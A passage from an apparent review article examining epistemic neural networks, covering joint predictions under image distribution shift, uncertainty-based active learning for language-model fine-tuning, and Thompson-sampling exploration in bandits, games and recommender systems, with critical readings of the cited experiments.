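The ranking partly contradicts the DeepMind experiments. Across the eight regression datasets, ordinary ensembles had an average rank of 1.91 on a scale from 0 (best) to 6 (worst). Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding sampling method for Bayesian neural networks, came first at 1.82. Bayes by backprop averaged 4.36, and dropout came last at 4.73. Those two also ranked poorly on the testbed, but there ordinary ensembles were in the same group. The data and tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other, but ordinary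 ensembles' weakness on dyadic batches may not carry over to problems that depend on the relation between different inputs.

The cross-normalised score is hard to apply to ImageNet because it assumes that the outputs are numbers with a joint normal distribution, whose means and variances can be replaced without changing the correlations. With class labels, the individual predictions cannot be separated as easily from the dependence between them.

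Kirsch and colleagues object that dyadic sampling essentially measures only how well a model can update on two fixed examples at a time. They suggest using repeated examples in active learning instead, by duplicating the pool of unlabelled examples or letting a model select the same example more than once. A model with poor joint predictions would then keep selecting copies of one informative example. The one-label model would pass this part of the test because it assigns no value to a second copy, but it could not detect that two different photographs provide similar information.

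Their second proposal would expose it. The proposal is to update a model's predictions on some new labels without retraining, then compare the result with a model retrained on the same labels. Following Bayes' rule, each candidate network gets a weight equal to the product of the probabilities it gave to the new labels, and the new prediction is the weighted average over candidates. A model with good joint predictions should come close to the retrained one. The one-label model's predictions would not improve on any image outside the new examples.

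In a first experiment, they applied this to dropout networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added training examples five at a time in two sequences, one random and one chosen to be informative. The changes below are relative to a model that ignored the five new labels.

| Five new examples | Accuracy after updating without retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
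| Random | No change | +1.8 points |
| Informative | −5.7 points | +2.0 points |

Updating thus did harm on the examples that should have helped most. They used 10,000 candidate networks for each update, so a shortage of samples is not an easy explanation, although they suspect that even this many may cover too little of such a large space of weights. They call the experiment initial, and it tested only dropout, which Wang and colleagues had ranked last, so we don't know whether an epinet would do better. The experiment does show that this test is demanding, and a good result on it would be stronger evidence of useful joint predictions than a good dyadic score.

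### Photographs unlike the training set

A system that needs to recognise its own ignorance will need to do so most when its inputs differ from its training data. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, took the ResNets, epinets and ensembles from the ImageNet experiment and tested them without retraining on three other collections:

- ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they fool a ResNet-50. The objects belong to the usual classes.
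- ImageNet-O contains photographs of things outside the 1,000 training classes.
- ImageNet-C contains ordinary test images with 16 types of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity.

On the first two, the models chose among only 200 of the classes. The largest ensemble had 30 members. The epinet compared with its base ResNet as follows:

| Collection | Marginal results | Joint log loss |
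|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Similar accuracy, better calibration, slightly lower log loss | Much lower |
| ImageNet-O | Slightly better at picking out the foreign images | No score, because no label is correct |
| ImageNet-C | Similar error and log loss, slightly better calibration | Much lower |

The epinet's joint log loss was also far below that of the ensembles. On the marginal measures, larger ensembles were no more accurate than smaller ones on ImageNet-A and were worse calibrated on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-A comparison put the ensembles at a disadvantage, since every member was a ResNet-50 and the images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

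The joint results look like evidence that the epinet responds well to unfamiliar images, but the one-label rule offers a less impressive explanation. Suppose a model gives the right class of each photograph a probability of only 0.05. Multiplying the marginals costs 10 × 3.00 = 30 nats, while the one-label model pays 6. The rule now saves 24 nats, compared with 1.8 when the right class had a probability of 0.8. The saving is always eight times the marginal log loss, so it grows as a model gets worse at recognising the images. A large gap in joint log loss on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C therefore does not show that the epinet detected the shift. (This calculation, too, is not in the paper.)

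### What the epinet did not fix

The epinet's accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed below 10 per cent, while the models gave their predicted class an average probability of between 34 and 42 per cent. They were far too confident, since a well-calibrated model's average confidence would also be below 10 per cent. Lu and colleagues nevertheless consider the models' confidence reasonable, citing this average and the fact that fewer than 5 per cent of the images led to a wrong prediction with more than 95 per cent confidence.

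The results on ImageNet-O were worse. Lu and colleagues measured how well a model's highest class probability separated foreign images from ordinary ones, treating a lower probability as a sign that the image was foreign. The epinet did best, followed by the ResNet and then the ensemble, but even the epinet was not much better than random guessing. On average, the ResNets and ensembles were *more* confident about foreign images than about ordinary ones, while the epinet's confidence was almost the same for both.

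This test used only marginal predictions, as is usual for ImageNet-O. Lu and colleagues did not try to detect foreign images by how much the epinet's predictions vary across values of z, so the poor result doesn't settle whether the epinet had useful information about which images were foreign. This was an important comparison to leave out, because the method is meant to help identify what a network has not learned.

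On ImageNet-C, all the models became less confident as the corruption grew more severe, although none had been trained on corrupted images like these. This is desirable, but the plain ResNets did it too, so it was not a benefit of the epinet.

Sharpening with the temperatures that had improved results on ordinary ImageNet photographs made every model worse on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-C, it made the ResNets and epinets worse and helped only ensembles with more than three members. Sharpening mostly strengthens correct predictions on ordinary photographs, where a model is usually right, but it more often strengthens wrong ones on shifted images. Tuning an epinet's temperature on familiar data may therefore make its predictions worse on unfamiliar data.

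Lu and colleagues conclude that the epinet is a useful tool but far from a complete solution. They suggest that it needs a stronger prior that allows for inputs unlike the training data, and that training on altered copies of the images might supply it. The prior network in these experiments was a random function with no information about how images can change. They evaluated only one trained version of each model and left it to later work to measure how much the results vary between training runs.

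These experiments used networks that are small by current standards. A non-exhaustive literature search in October 2026 found no joint scores for large pretrained vision models on shifted images. Researchers do study the epistemic uncertainty of such models, but with other measures. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text on three shifted collections, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Its method, REPVLM, estimates uncertainty from how dense the data are around an image's position in the model's internal space. REPVLM was the only method compared that had a rank correlation of 1.000 in all nine shifted settings. Dropout gave highly variable results on ObjectNet.

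A density estimate of this kind measures how unfamiliar an image is, which is close to what ImageNet-O requires. It does not give a joint prediction, because it contains no information about which labels would occur together.

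## Choosing which texts to label when fine-tuning a language model

Someone with a limited budget for labels needs to know which ones would improve a model most. In active learning, the model's own uncertainty guides that choice. The process starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the examples labelled so far.
2. Give each unlabelled example a score meant to reflect how useful its label would be.
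3. Ask people to label the examples with the highest scores.
4. Add these examples to the training set and return to step 1.

Researchers usually simulate this loop with a dataset that is already labelled, hiding each label until the loop selects its text. In real projects, labels can be expensive. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of up to five dollars per sentence for specialist work.

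### Two film reviews with the same prediction

Suppose a language model is learning to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it gives each of two reviews a 50 per cent chance of being positive. The first reads "Exactly what you would expect from this director", and half of all readers would call it positive. The second reads "An absolute belter". Every reader who knows the British slang would call it positive, but the word "belter" was missing from the training data. Labelling the first review records one reader's opinion, and the right prediction stays near 50 per cent. Labelling the second resolves the uncertainty and also helps the model classify other reviews that contain "belter".

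An epinet can represent the difference. Let the epistemic index z have two equally likely values. For the ambiguous review, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 under both. For the slang review, it gives 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Write p(c | x, z) for the probability of class c for text x at a fixed z, and p(c | x) for its average over z. Three common scores are:

- **Entropy:** −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the classes.
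- **Variance:** the average over z of Σ [p(c | x, z) − p(c | x)]².
- **Mutual information:** the entropy of p(c | x) minus the average over z of the entropy of p(c | x, z). Researchers call this score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

| | Ambiguous review | Slang review |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.32 |
| BALD | 0 | 0.37 |

Entropy and the margin rule, which selects texts whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities, use only the marginal prediction, so they cannot distinguish between the reviews. In terms of joint predictions, the variance score is the probability that two readers would give the text the same label, minus what that probability would be if their labels were independent. For the slang review, this is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

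Selecting texts by entropy wastes the most labels when the pool contains many ambiguous texts. Their entropy stays high no matter how many similar texts people label, so the loop keeps selecting more of them. If the pool contains few ambiguous texts, most of the uncertainty is epistemic, and the three scores should rank the texts similarly.

### BERT on the GLUE tasks

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) tested these scores on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT has just over 100 million parameters, which was already small in 2022. The researchers used the eight classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language problems. They tuned their methods on MNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

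"Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks" attaches an epinet with a ten-dimensional index to BERT's last hidden layer. For each training step, the method draws 40 texts at random, scores them, and trains on the four with the highest scores, rather than scoring the whole pool and retraining from scratch.

The baseline was an ordinary BERT trained on random subsets containing 1 to 100 per cent of the labels. For each subset, the researchers tried 18 combinations of batch size and learning rate and chose the best stopping point in hindsight. This made the baseline harder to beat than it would be in practice, because a developer with a new task could not choose the stopping point that way. The other methods kept their MNLI settings on every task.

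| Network | Selection rule | Labels needed to match the baseline trained on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with an epinet | Variance or BALD | About half |
| BERT with dropout, or an ensemble | Variance | Significantly fewer than all |
| Plain BERT | Entropy or margin | Never matched it on MNLI |
| BERT with an epinet | Random | Never matched it on many of the tasks |

With either epistemic score, the epinet also ended with better accuracy than the baseline. Its advantage over dropout and ensembles was mainly computational.

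The figure of one half is a geometric mean over the eight tasks, with three training runs for each. A task that needed a quarter of the labels and one that needed all of them would have the same mean. Osband and colleagues plotted each task's results without stating values and described the pattern as somewhat consistent. Entropy and margin saved labels on some tasks, though not on MNLI.

### The epinet's share of the gain

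Two things changed between the baseline and the best method: the network and the selection rule. On MNLI, Osband and colleagues also tested them in other combinations. These are the accuracies relative to the baseline:

| | Random selection | Entropy or margin | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | Baseline | Below | Not possible |
| BERT with an epinet | The same | Above | Highest |

The entry for the epinet with random selection comes from a version tuned as thoroughly as the baseline. The epinet therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself, but only when its predictions are used to choose which examples to label.

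But the middle column fits poorly with the argument about ambiguous texts. Choosing texts by entropy did worse than the baseline with plain BERT but better than it with an epinet, although entropy still cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Osband and colleagues attribute the failure with plain BERT to the rule's preference for noisy examples. They attribute its success with the epinet to MNLI having no noisy labels, so that marginal and epistemic scores mostly agree. It is hard to see how both explanations can be true.

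Another possible explanation is that the entropy of an averaged prediction includes epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. If a plain network assigns 99 per cent probability to the wrong label for an unfamiliar text, its prediction has low entropy and the loop does not select the text. If an epinet gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 under different values of z, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is the highest possible. On a dataset with little ambiguity, an epinet could therefore greatly improve selection by entropy.

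The Neural Testbed provides cleaner evidence that ambiguity matters, because its labels are random by design. Osband and colleagues used problems with ten-dimensional inputs and 200 training examples, and chose one example at a time from the full set. On these problems, entropy and margin did significantly worse than the epistemic scores, with or without an epinet.

Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, tested epinets independently on BERT-type models for Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. They measured F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses, and averaged its change from ordinary fine-tuning over many combinations of settings:

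| Setting | Average change in F1 | Share of labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | +1.89% | 90.7% |
| Network with an epinet | +2.39% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | +2.28% | 92.1% |
| BALD | +2.32% | 87.9% |
| Variance | +2.26% | 89.7% |

The epinet helped a little, and the choice among the three scores hardly affected F1. BALD and variance require an epinet, while the entropy average also includes plain networks, so the comparison should, if anything, favour BALD and variance. The best configuration used entropy for Slovak and Icelandic and BALD for Maltese and Turkish. However, the models used about nine tenths of the available labels, so even a good selection rule could make little difference, and each result averages only three runs.

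### Comparisons with random selection

In many experiments, active learning does no better than picking examples at random. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) lists six studies from 2009 to 2023 that found this. In one of them, which trained models to answer questions about images, eight selection methods failed to beat random choice because the pool contained clusters of unusual examples. The same problem appears in natural language inference, the type of task in MNLI, where uncertainty-based methods matched and even beat random selection once researchers removed the examples that were hardest to learn. A text can therefore have a high uncertainty score even if the model would not learn from it once it was labeled.

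Flores and colleagues tested three newer models, the largest being Llama 3.1-8B, on translation from English into Afrikaans, German or Filipino. They fine-tuned the models on 100 or 500 sentences from a pool of 10,000. With 100 sentences, testing six selection rules on each model and language gave 54 comparisons with random choice. The rules did significantly better in only seven of these, by less than two points on a 100-point measure of translation quality.

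Even seven successes may overstate the benefit of active learning, since about three of 54 such tests would come out significant by chance. But with only three training runs per combination, the tests could also have missed modest gains. BALD had three of the seven successes, in nine attempts, more than any other rule. That is at most a hint in favour of epistemic scores, and none of the models had an epinet.

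To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 100 random sets of 100 sentences and compared the results with each set's average uncertainty and diversity. Average BALD scores had correlations between −0.09 and 0.09 with translation quality, and all the measures together explained at most 15 per cent of the variance in quality. These results are limited evidence against BALD, because averages over 100 random sentences differ little from one set to the next, whereas a selection rule picks sentences with extreme scores.

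More troublingly, Flores and colleagues found that shuffling the same 100 sentences accounted for between 53 and 90 per cent of the variance in quality. After one shuffle, the model wrongly used the Filipino word for "prayer" in 253 of 1,012 test sentences, a mistake it did not make after another shuffle. With so few examples, the randomness of training can hide the effect of choosing better ones. Flores and colleagues used a single learning rate and mostly one batch size, and acknowledge that larger batches might reduce the effect of sentence order.

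These findings don't directly contradict the GLUE result. Osband and colleagues measured how many labels a model needs to match one trained on the complete dataset, while Flores and colleagues measured what it gains from the first few hundred labels. Active learning could help in the first case and not the second, although it is most appealing in practice when labels are scarce.

### Bayesian adapters on a larger model

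Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, ran the loop on Qwen3-VL-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The model had to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas. The researchers froze its original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Bayesian adapters treat some or all of these added weights the way a Bayesian neural network treats its weights.

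The loop started with ten random examples. In each round, the researchers trained a new adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 random candidates, and added the ten highest-scoring ones. They scored candidates by entropy with ordinary adapters and by BALD with Bayesian ones. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation achieved better log loss. However, on the usual calibration tests, rescaling an ordinary adapter's outputs with a temperature often worked about as well as the Bayesian methods.

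The experiment doesn't show that BALD selected better examples, although Samplawski and colleagues take the result as a stronger case for Bayesian adapters. The adapter and the selection rule changed together, and they describe no comparison with random selection. In another of their experiments, Bayesian adapters had better uncertainty scores on small training sets that no selection rule had chosen. That advantage could explain some or all of the difference in the active-learning results. Running every adapter with both random and uncertainty-based selection would separate the two effects, as the comparison on MNLI did for the epinet.

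Uncertainty can also help choose which labeled examples to train on, which saves training time rather than labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes this for teaching language models to follow instructions. It combines GPT-2, a small older model, with an ensemble of adapters on a frozen network, because training a full ensemble of large language models takes too much compute.

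### Uncertainty about parameters and about predictions

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD has a more basic problem. BALD measures how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters, or about z in an epinet, but most users care only about particular predictions. Suppose the pool of film reviews also contains tax notices. The model may be very uncertain how to label a tax notice, so BALD gives it a high score, even though the label would not improve predictions about films.

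Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be unlimited. In their example, a model predicts a curve, and the user wants to know its height between 0 and 1. The loop measures the curve at M, 2M and so on up to M², for some large number M. As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve grows without limit, but the information gained about its height between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

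Their alternative is expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a candidate's label would reveal about the labels of target inputs x*, drawn from the kind of data the user wants to predict:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of KL[p(y, y* | x, x*) ‖ p(y | x) p(y* | x*)].

The mutual information between the labels of two inputs is the KL divergence between the model's joint prediction for them and the product of its marginals. Suppose the candidate for labelling is the review "An absolute belter" and the target is another review with the same slang. If the model gives each review a 0.9 probability of being positive under one value of the epistemic index z and 0.1 under another, equally likely value, the joint probability that both are positive is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the product of the marginals. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats. If the candidate is instead a tax notice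 whose label is independent of the target's under the joint prediction, the KL divergence is zero, even if the tax notice has a high BALD score.

The one-label model from the ImageNet calculation gets the highest BALD score possible for its marginals, but its EPIG is zero whenever the target is a different photograph. A good joint score on repeated inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a useful EPIG.

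In a simulation with two-dimensional inputs, a pool of 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than random selection. BALD did worse as the pool grew, because larger pools contained more extreme and irrelevant points. EPIG performed well with the large pool. It also matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets and beat it on three versions of the MNIST digits. Its advantage over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. Bickford Smith and colleagues did not test language models. EPIG also takes more computation than BALD in classification, because it compares each candidate with many targets.

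This weakness of BALD was probably hard to see in the GLUE experiment, because the training texts all belonged to the task and choosing four texts from 40 random candidates limits how often the loop can pick the strangest ones in the pool. Neither condition would hold for a developer who scores millions of web pages.

Even uncertainty about a relevant prediction may not affect the final answer. Suppose a model gives one review a 0.95 probability of being positive under one z and 0.55 under another, and gives a second review 0.6 and 0.4. The variance score is higher for the first review (0.08 against 0.02), but the more likely label changes with z only for the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends a score that counts only such changes, and reports that it needed the fewest labels on the datasets tested. This score suits a user who wants accurate classifications,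 but someone who needs good probabilities would still benefit from labeling the first review.

Some newer models can produce the joint prediction for EPIG without an epinet. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the score to tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples as input and make predictions for new rows without retraining. The method adds a candidate to the table with each of its possible labels in turn and records the resulting prediction for a target row. By the chain rule, multiplying each label's probability by that prediction gives the joint prediction for the two rows. The weights stay frozen, but the model has to run again for every possible label of every candidate.

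## Exploration in bandits, games and recommendation

In active learning, a poorly chosen label costs only its price. An agent in a bandit or a game pays for its experiments with lost reward. An ENN turns Thompson sampling, the exploration rule described earlier, into a short loop:

1. Draw one epistemic index z at random.
2. Predict the reward of every action under that z, and take the action with the highest prediction.
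3. Observe the reward and train the network on the data so far.
4. Return to step 1.

The loop takes little compute because the agent draws z instead of a complete model from the posterior. The agent never averages over z or computes a joint prediction, but the quality of its joint predictions still matters because it depends on whether the values of z correspond to plausible models.

### Three flips of two coins

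Suppose an agent gets three flips and chooses the fair coin or the fixed coin before each one. Heads gives a reward of 1.10 with the fair coin and 1 with the fixed coin, and tails gives no reward.

A learner with only marginal predictions values a flip of the fair coin at 0.55 and a flip of the fixed coin at 0.50. It flips the fair coin and learns nothing about the fixed one, so it chooses the fair coin twice more. Its expected total over the three flips is 1.65.

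An ENN learner can use an index that is +1 or −1, with the fixed coin landing heads under +1 and tails under −1. One possible run goes like this:

| Flip | z drawn | Value of fair coin | Value of fixed coin | Choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.55 | 0 | Fair coin, tails |
| 2 | +1 | 0.55 | 1 | Fixed coin, heads |
| 3 | −1 | 0.55 | 1 | Fixed coin, heads |

After the second flip, training moves the fixed coin's value to 1 under both indices, so the third draw no longer affects the choice. If the fixed coin had landed tails, its value would have become 0 under both, and the agent would have gone back to the fair coin. Averaged over all possible runs, this learner earns about 1.89, while the best plan, which is to flip the fixed coin first, earns 2.05.

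Without the extra 0.10 for the fair coin, a marginal-only learner that broke ties at random would try the fixed coin half the time, as Thompson sampling does. The earlier bandit example needed many known arms to make the two behave differently.

### One index for a whole episode

In many games, the reward arrives only after a long series of moves. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* adapts the loop to this setting with an algorithm called ENN-DQN. A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts the total future reward of each action in each state. ENN-DQN replaces this network with an ENN, draws one z at the start of each episode, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that z at every step until the episode ends.

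Suppose a reward lies ten steps to the right, and half of the values of z predict a reward there. If the agent keeps one z for the whole episode, it walks all the way in half of its episodes and finds the reward after two episodes on average. If it redraws z before every step, it has a 1/2 chance of turning back each time, so it completes the walk with probability 1/2¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average.

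For this to work, a z that predicts a reward at the end of the walk must also give a high value to the first step. Training spreads the values backwards. After an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′ with reward r, the loss is

[f(s, z)ₐ − r − γ max f′(s′, z)]².

Here f(s, z)ₐ is the predicted value of action a, f′ is an older copy of the network, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the reinforcement-learning experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. Because the same z appears on both sides, a high value for a distant state under one z also raises the value, under that z, of the steps that lead there.

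In *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that their agent, HyperAgent, performed nearly identically whether it drew a separate index for each state or used one index for all states. This result suggests that the argument above has limits. The calculation assumes that the agent turns back half the time at every step, but if training makes unexplored states look attractive under most indices, the agent will usually keep going even when the index changes.

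### The 2023 experiments

The DeepMind team first tested the loop on the Neural Testbed's 1,000-arm bandit, this time with 100 random numbers describing each arm. They compared the epinet with five of the earlier methods (the plain network, the ordinary ensemble, dropout, the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions), repeating the experiment 30 times. The epinet had the lowest regret at every stage and used orders of magnitude less computation than the large ensembles.

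Joint scores on the Neural Testbed had a correlation of 0.73 with performance in this bandit (bootstrapped interval 0.65 to 0.81), while marginal scores had a correlation of −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21). The doubts about the earlier bandit experiment apply here too. The data points are repeated runs of only six networks, so the interval for the joint scores is narrower than the evidence justifies, and the correlation may largely reflect the value of prior functions.

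The team then compared the networks on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement-learning tasks that each test one ability, such as exploration, memory or coping with noise. The networks differed most in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent descends one row per move and only one sequence of left and right moves leads to the main reward.

| Network | Exploration in bsuite |
|---|---|
| Plain network | Extremely poor |
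| Ordinary ensemble, dropout | Much like the plain network |
| Hypermodel | Better, but not on the hardest tasks |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Consistently solved large DeepSea grids |
| Epinet | Also solved them consistently, with far less computation |

On tasks that didn't test exploration, the ensemble with prior functions mostly did about as well as an ordinary one. The plain network was already good at the basic tasks and fairly good at several others, so representing epistemic uncertainty helped mainly on tasks where exploration was the obstacle.

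The epinet's index had only two dimensions in these tasks, although the linear theorem requires many. The scale of rewards varies between tasks, and the epinet seemed less robust to these changes than the other methods, even after the researchers normalised the prior functions' output with data from 100 random moves. This is consistent with Thompson sampling's dependence on a well-chosen prior scale.

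### News and video recommendations

Recommendation is a natural use for these methods, because a service observes a user's reaction only to the items it shows. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023) tested epinets on two sets of recorded reactions and a toy simulation. Van Roy also belonged to the DeepMind team.

The first dataset, MIND, comes from Microsoft's news service. It records which articles a reader was shown together and which ones they clicked. The agent picks one of those articles and receives the recorded response. The second, KuaiRec, contains the reactions of 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the agent can recommend almost any of them. Both datasets contain real responses, but users can't change their behaviour in response to the agent's recommendations. On MIND, the agent can explore only the articles that Microsoft's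 system chose to show.

The baselines included greedy choice, an ensemble with prior functions, and ε-greedy, which acts greedily except for a small share of random choices. Zhu and Van Roy combined each with several recommendation networks. They also designed their own network, ENR. A standard epinet receives only the last hidden layer, whereas ENR's uncertainty network receives separate summaries of the user and the item, along with their element-by-element product. These are the best results for each strategy across the networks tried:

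| Strategy | MIND click rate, while learning | MIND click rate, unseen users | KuaiRec rating, while learning | KuaiRec rating, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.182 | 0.178 | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.209 | 0.206 | 2.55 | 2.47 |
| Epinet | 0.219 | 0.214 | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| ENR | 0.228 | 0.220 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Zhu and Van Roy report that ENR beat the best baseline by 9 per cent in click rate on MIND and by 6 per cent in ratings on KuaiRec. The epinet itself accounts for only part of these gains. On MIND, the standard epinet improved on the ensemble by about 5 per cent, and ENR's design added the rest. On KuaiRec's unseen users, the standard epinet was level with the ensemble, so the whole gain came from ENR's design. On MIND, the ensemble needed 142,000 interactions to reach a click rate of 0.2, the standard epinet 145,000 and ENR 62,000.

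Zhu and Van Roy did not combine ENR's richer inputs with an ensemble or ε-greedy, so it is unclear whether the gain depends on the epinet. The choice of network can matter as much as the exploration method. On KuaiRec, ε-greedy scored 1.41 with a plain network and 2.42 with neural collaborative filtering, a standard recommendation design. Adding an epinet to the plain network gave 2.43.

The savings in computation were smaller than in the DeepMind experiments. Training the ensemble took four to five times as long as training ENR, and their prediction times on MIND were similar. Even simplified versions of some baselines that estimate uncertainty from the network's gradients took from ten to more than a hundred times as long to choose an action.

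### A live test on Facebook Reels

A greedy recommendation system may never show a new video that it underestimates. In *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), Jeon, Lyu and colleagues from Meta and Stanford, including Zhu, tried the epinet on real users of Reels, Facebook's short-video service. They applied it to videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions.

The trial lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each group. An epinet with a five-dimensional index proposed videos for one group by Thompson sampling, while the existing model proposed them greedily for the other. A separate ranking system then selected which proposals to show.

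The epinet increased impressions by 17 per cent overall, with the largest increases among the videos that had been shown least. Likes per impression also rose most for these videos. Users watched a larger share of videos to the end, but a measure based on watch time improved less clearly.

The new system did better on these measures, but exploration may not have been the reason. Along with the epinet, it had an additional network for combining information about users and videos, which the control group's model lacked. Testing a greedy version of the new system would have separated the effect of exploration from that of the additional network.

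Both models trained on data pooled from all of the service's recommendation sources, and the epinet's own recommendations supplied only a tiny share of it. Jeon and colleagues argue that the pooling mattered little, because the model represented users in the two groups differently enough that data about one group had little influence on predictions for the other. If they are wrong, exploration had little opportunity to improve the epinet's model relative to the control's.

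The system also proposes several videos at once by taking the best ones under a single z, which is a poor way to build a varied selection. In the earlier film example, drawing "type A" would select films 1 and 3. Half of type B users dislike both, so the pair fails for a quarter of all users, whereas films 1 and 2 almost never fail together. Choosing films 1 and 2 requires comparing predictions across values of z, but Thompson sampling uses only one value.

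### GFlowNets and offline learning

Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), who were not part of the original group, tested epistemic neural networks in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object, such as a molecule, one step at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward, so an object with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1. Because it learns from objects it has built itself, it can keep building the first high-reward objects it finds and miss the others.

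Muhammad and Lahlou attached an epinet to the network that chooses each step in a GFlowNet, and drew its index once per object. They tested it on grids with high rewards near the four corners and almost none elsewhere. On an 8 × 8 grid with 100,000 attempts, the epinet version found all four high-reward regions, while an ordinary GFlowNet mostly found those near its starting corner. On a 16 × 16 grid with 32,000 attempts, the epinet version did poorly and was about as far from the target distribution as the ordinary GFlowNet.

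A modified version, which replaces the prior network's weighted sum with the output of one randomly chosen member, succeeded on both grids. As printed, the algorithm chooses this member again at every step, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for keeping one index throughout. On much larger grids, the modified version reduced the distance from the target distribution by only 10 per cent (64 × 64) and 6 per cent (128 × 128).

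They also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to generate sequences of balanced brackets. In 16,000 samples of length 16, it produced 260 of the 1,430 possible valid sequences with an epinet and 207 without. At length 32, the counts were 135 and 120 out of more than 35 million.

Muhammad and Lahlou cite the value of joint predictions as motivation for adding an epinet to a GFlowNet, but they did not measure joint log loss. The ensemble in their grid comparison also had no prior functions. Their results support adding the epinet but don't show that better joint predictions caused the improvement.

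Epinets can also be used in agents that cannot explore. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. The method uses the spread across z to build a set of plausible action values to guard against, and its training loss includes the kind of random perturbations that the linear theorem requires.

### Alternatives to the epinet

Ensembles with prior functions are the epinet's closest competitor. They matched it on bsuite and on KuaiRec's unseen users, though not in the large bandit, so the epinet's main advantage is that it needs less computation. That advantage shrinks when ensemble members share most of their weights. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), for example, adds an ensemble with 100 small prior networks to one shared language model.

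Hypermodels fell short on the hardest bsuite tasks, but HyperAgent, which is itself a hypermodel, solved DeepSea grids of up to 120 × 120. It makes only the last layer depend on the index:

f(s, ξ) = (Aξ + b) · φ(s) + (A₀ξ + b₀) · φ₀(s).

Here ξ corresponds to z, φ(s) is the last hidden layer, and the second product is a fixed prior. The term b · φ(s) is an ordinary network's output, and Aξ · φ(s) works like the learnable part of an epinet without hidden layers. Hypermodels and epinets are therefore partly different names for the same thing. On 26 Atari games, HyperAgent reached human-level performance after 1.5 million interactions. An ensemble with prior functions had twice as many parameters and scored 0.22, where human level is 1.

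*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, also led by Yingru Li, reports that its method has less regret than an epinet or an ensemble with prior functions for the same amount of computation, in a bandit whose reward is an unknown quadratic function. The method combines a shared set of random directions with new weights at each decision. For linear rewards, the paper proves that a number of directions proportional to d ln T is enough to match the order of Thompson sampling's regret, where d is the number of input dimensions and T is the number of steps.

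That is a large theoretical improvement on an earlier result, which required an ensemble that grew with the number of steps times the number of actions. But the constants are large. With ten dimensions, 10,000 steps, a prior variance of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the proof requires about 42,000 directions. The proof does not cover the version with a neural network. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) proposes reducing computation by replacing the ensemble with a single network, using a prior on the process that generates the agent's experience.

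Simple random exploration, such as ε-greedy, needs no model of uncertainty. On MIND, ε-greedy did no better than greedy choice, and neither reached a click rate of 0.2. On KuaiRec, with a good recommendation network, ε-greedy came within about 6 per cent of the standard epinet, which may be close enough for a small service. Random exploration is far less suitable when a reward depends on a long sequence of correct moves. On a DeepSea grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random finds the reward about once in a million episodes.

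## Learning from human feedback: choosing which answers people compare

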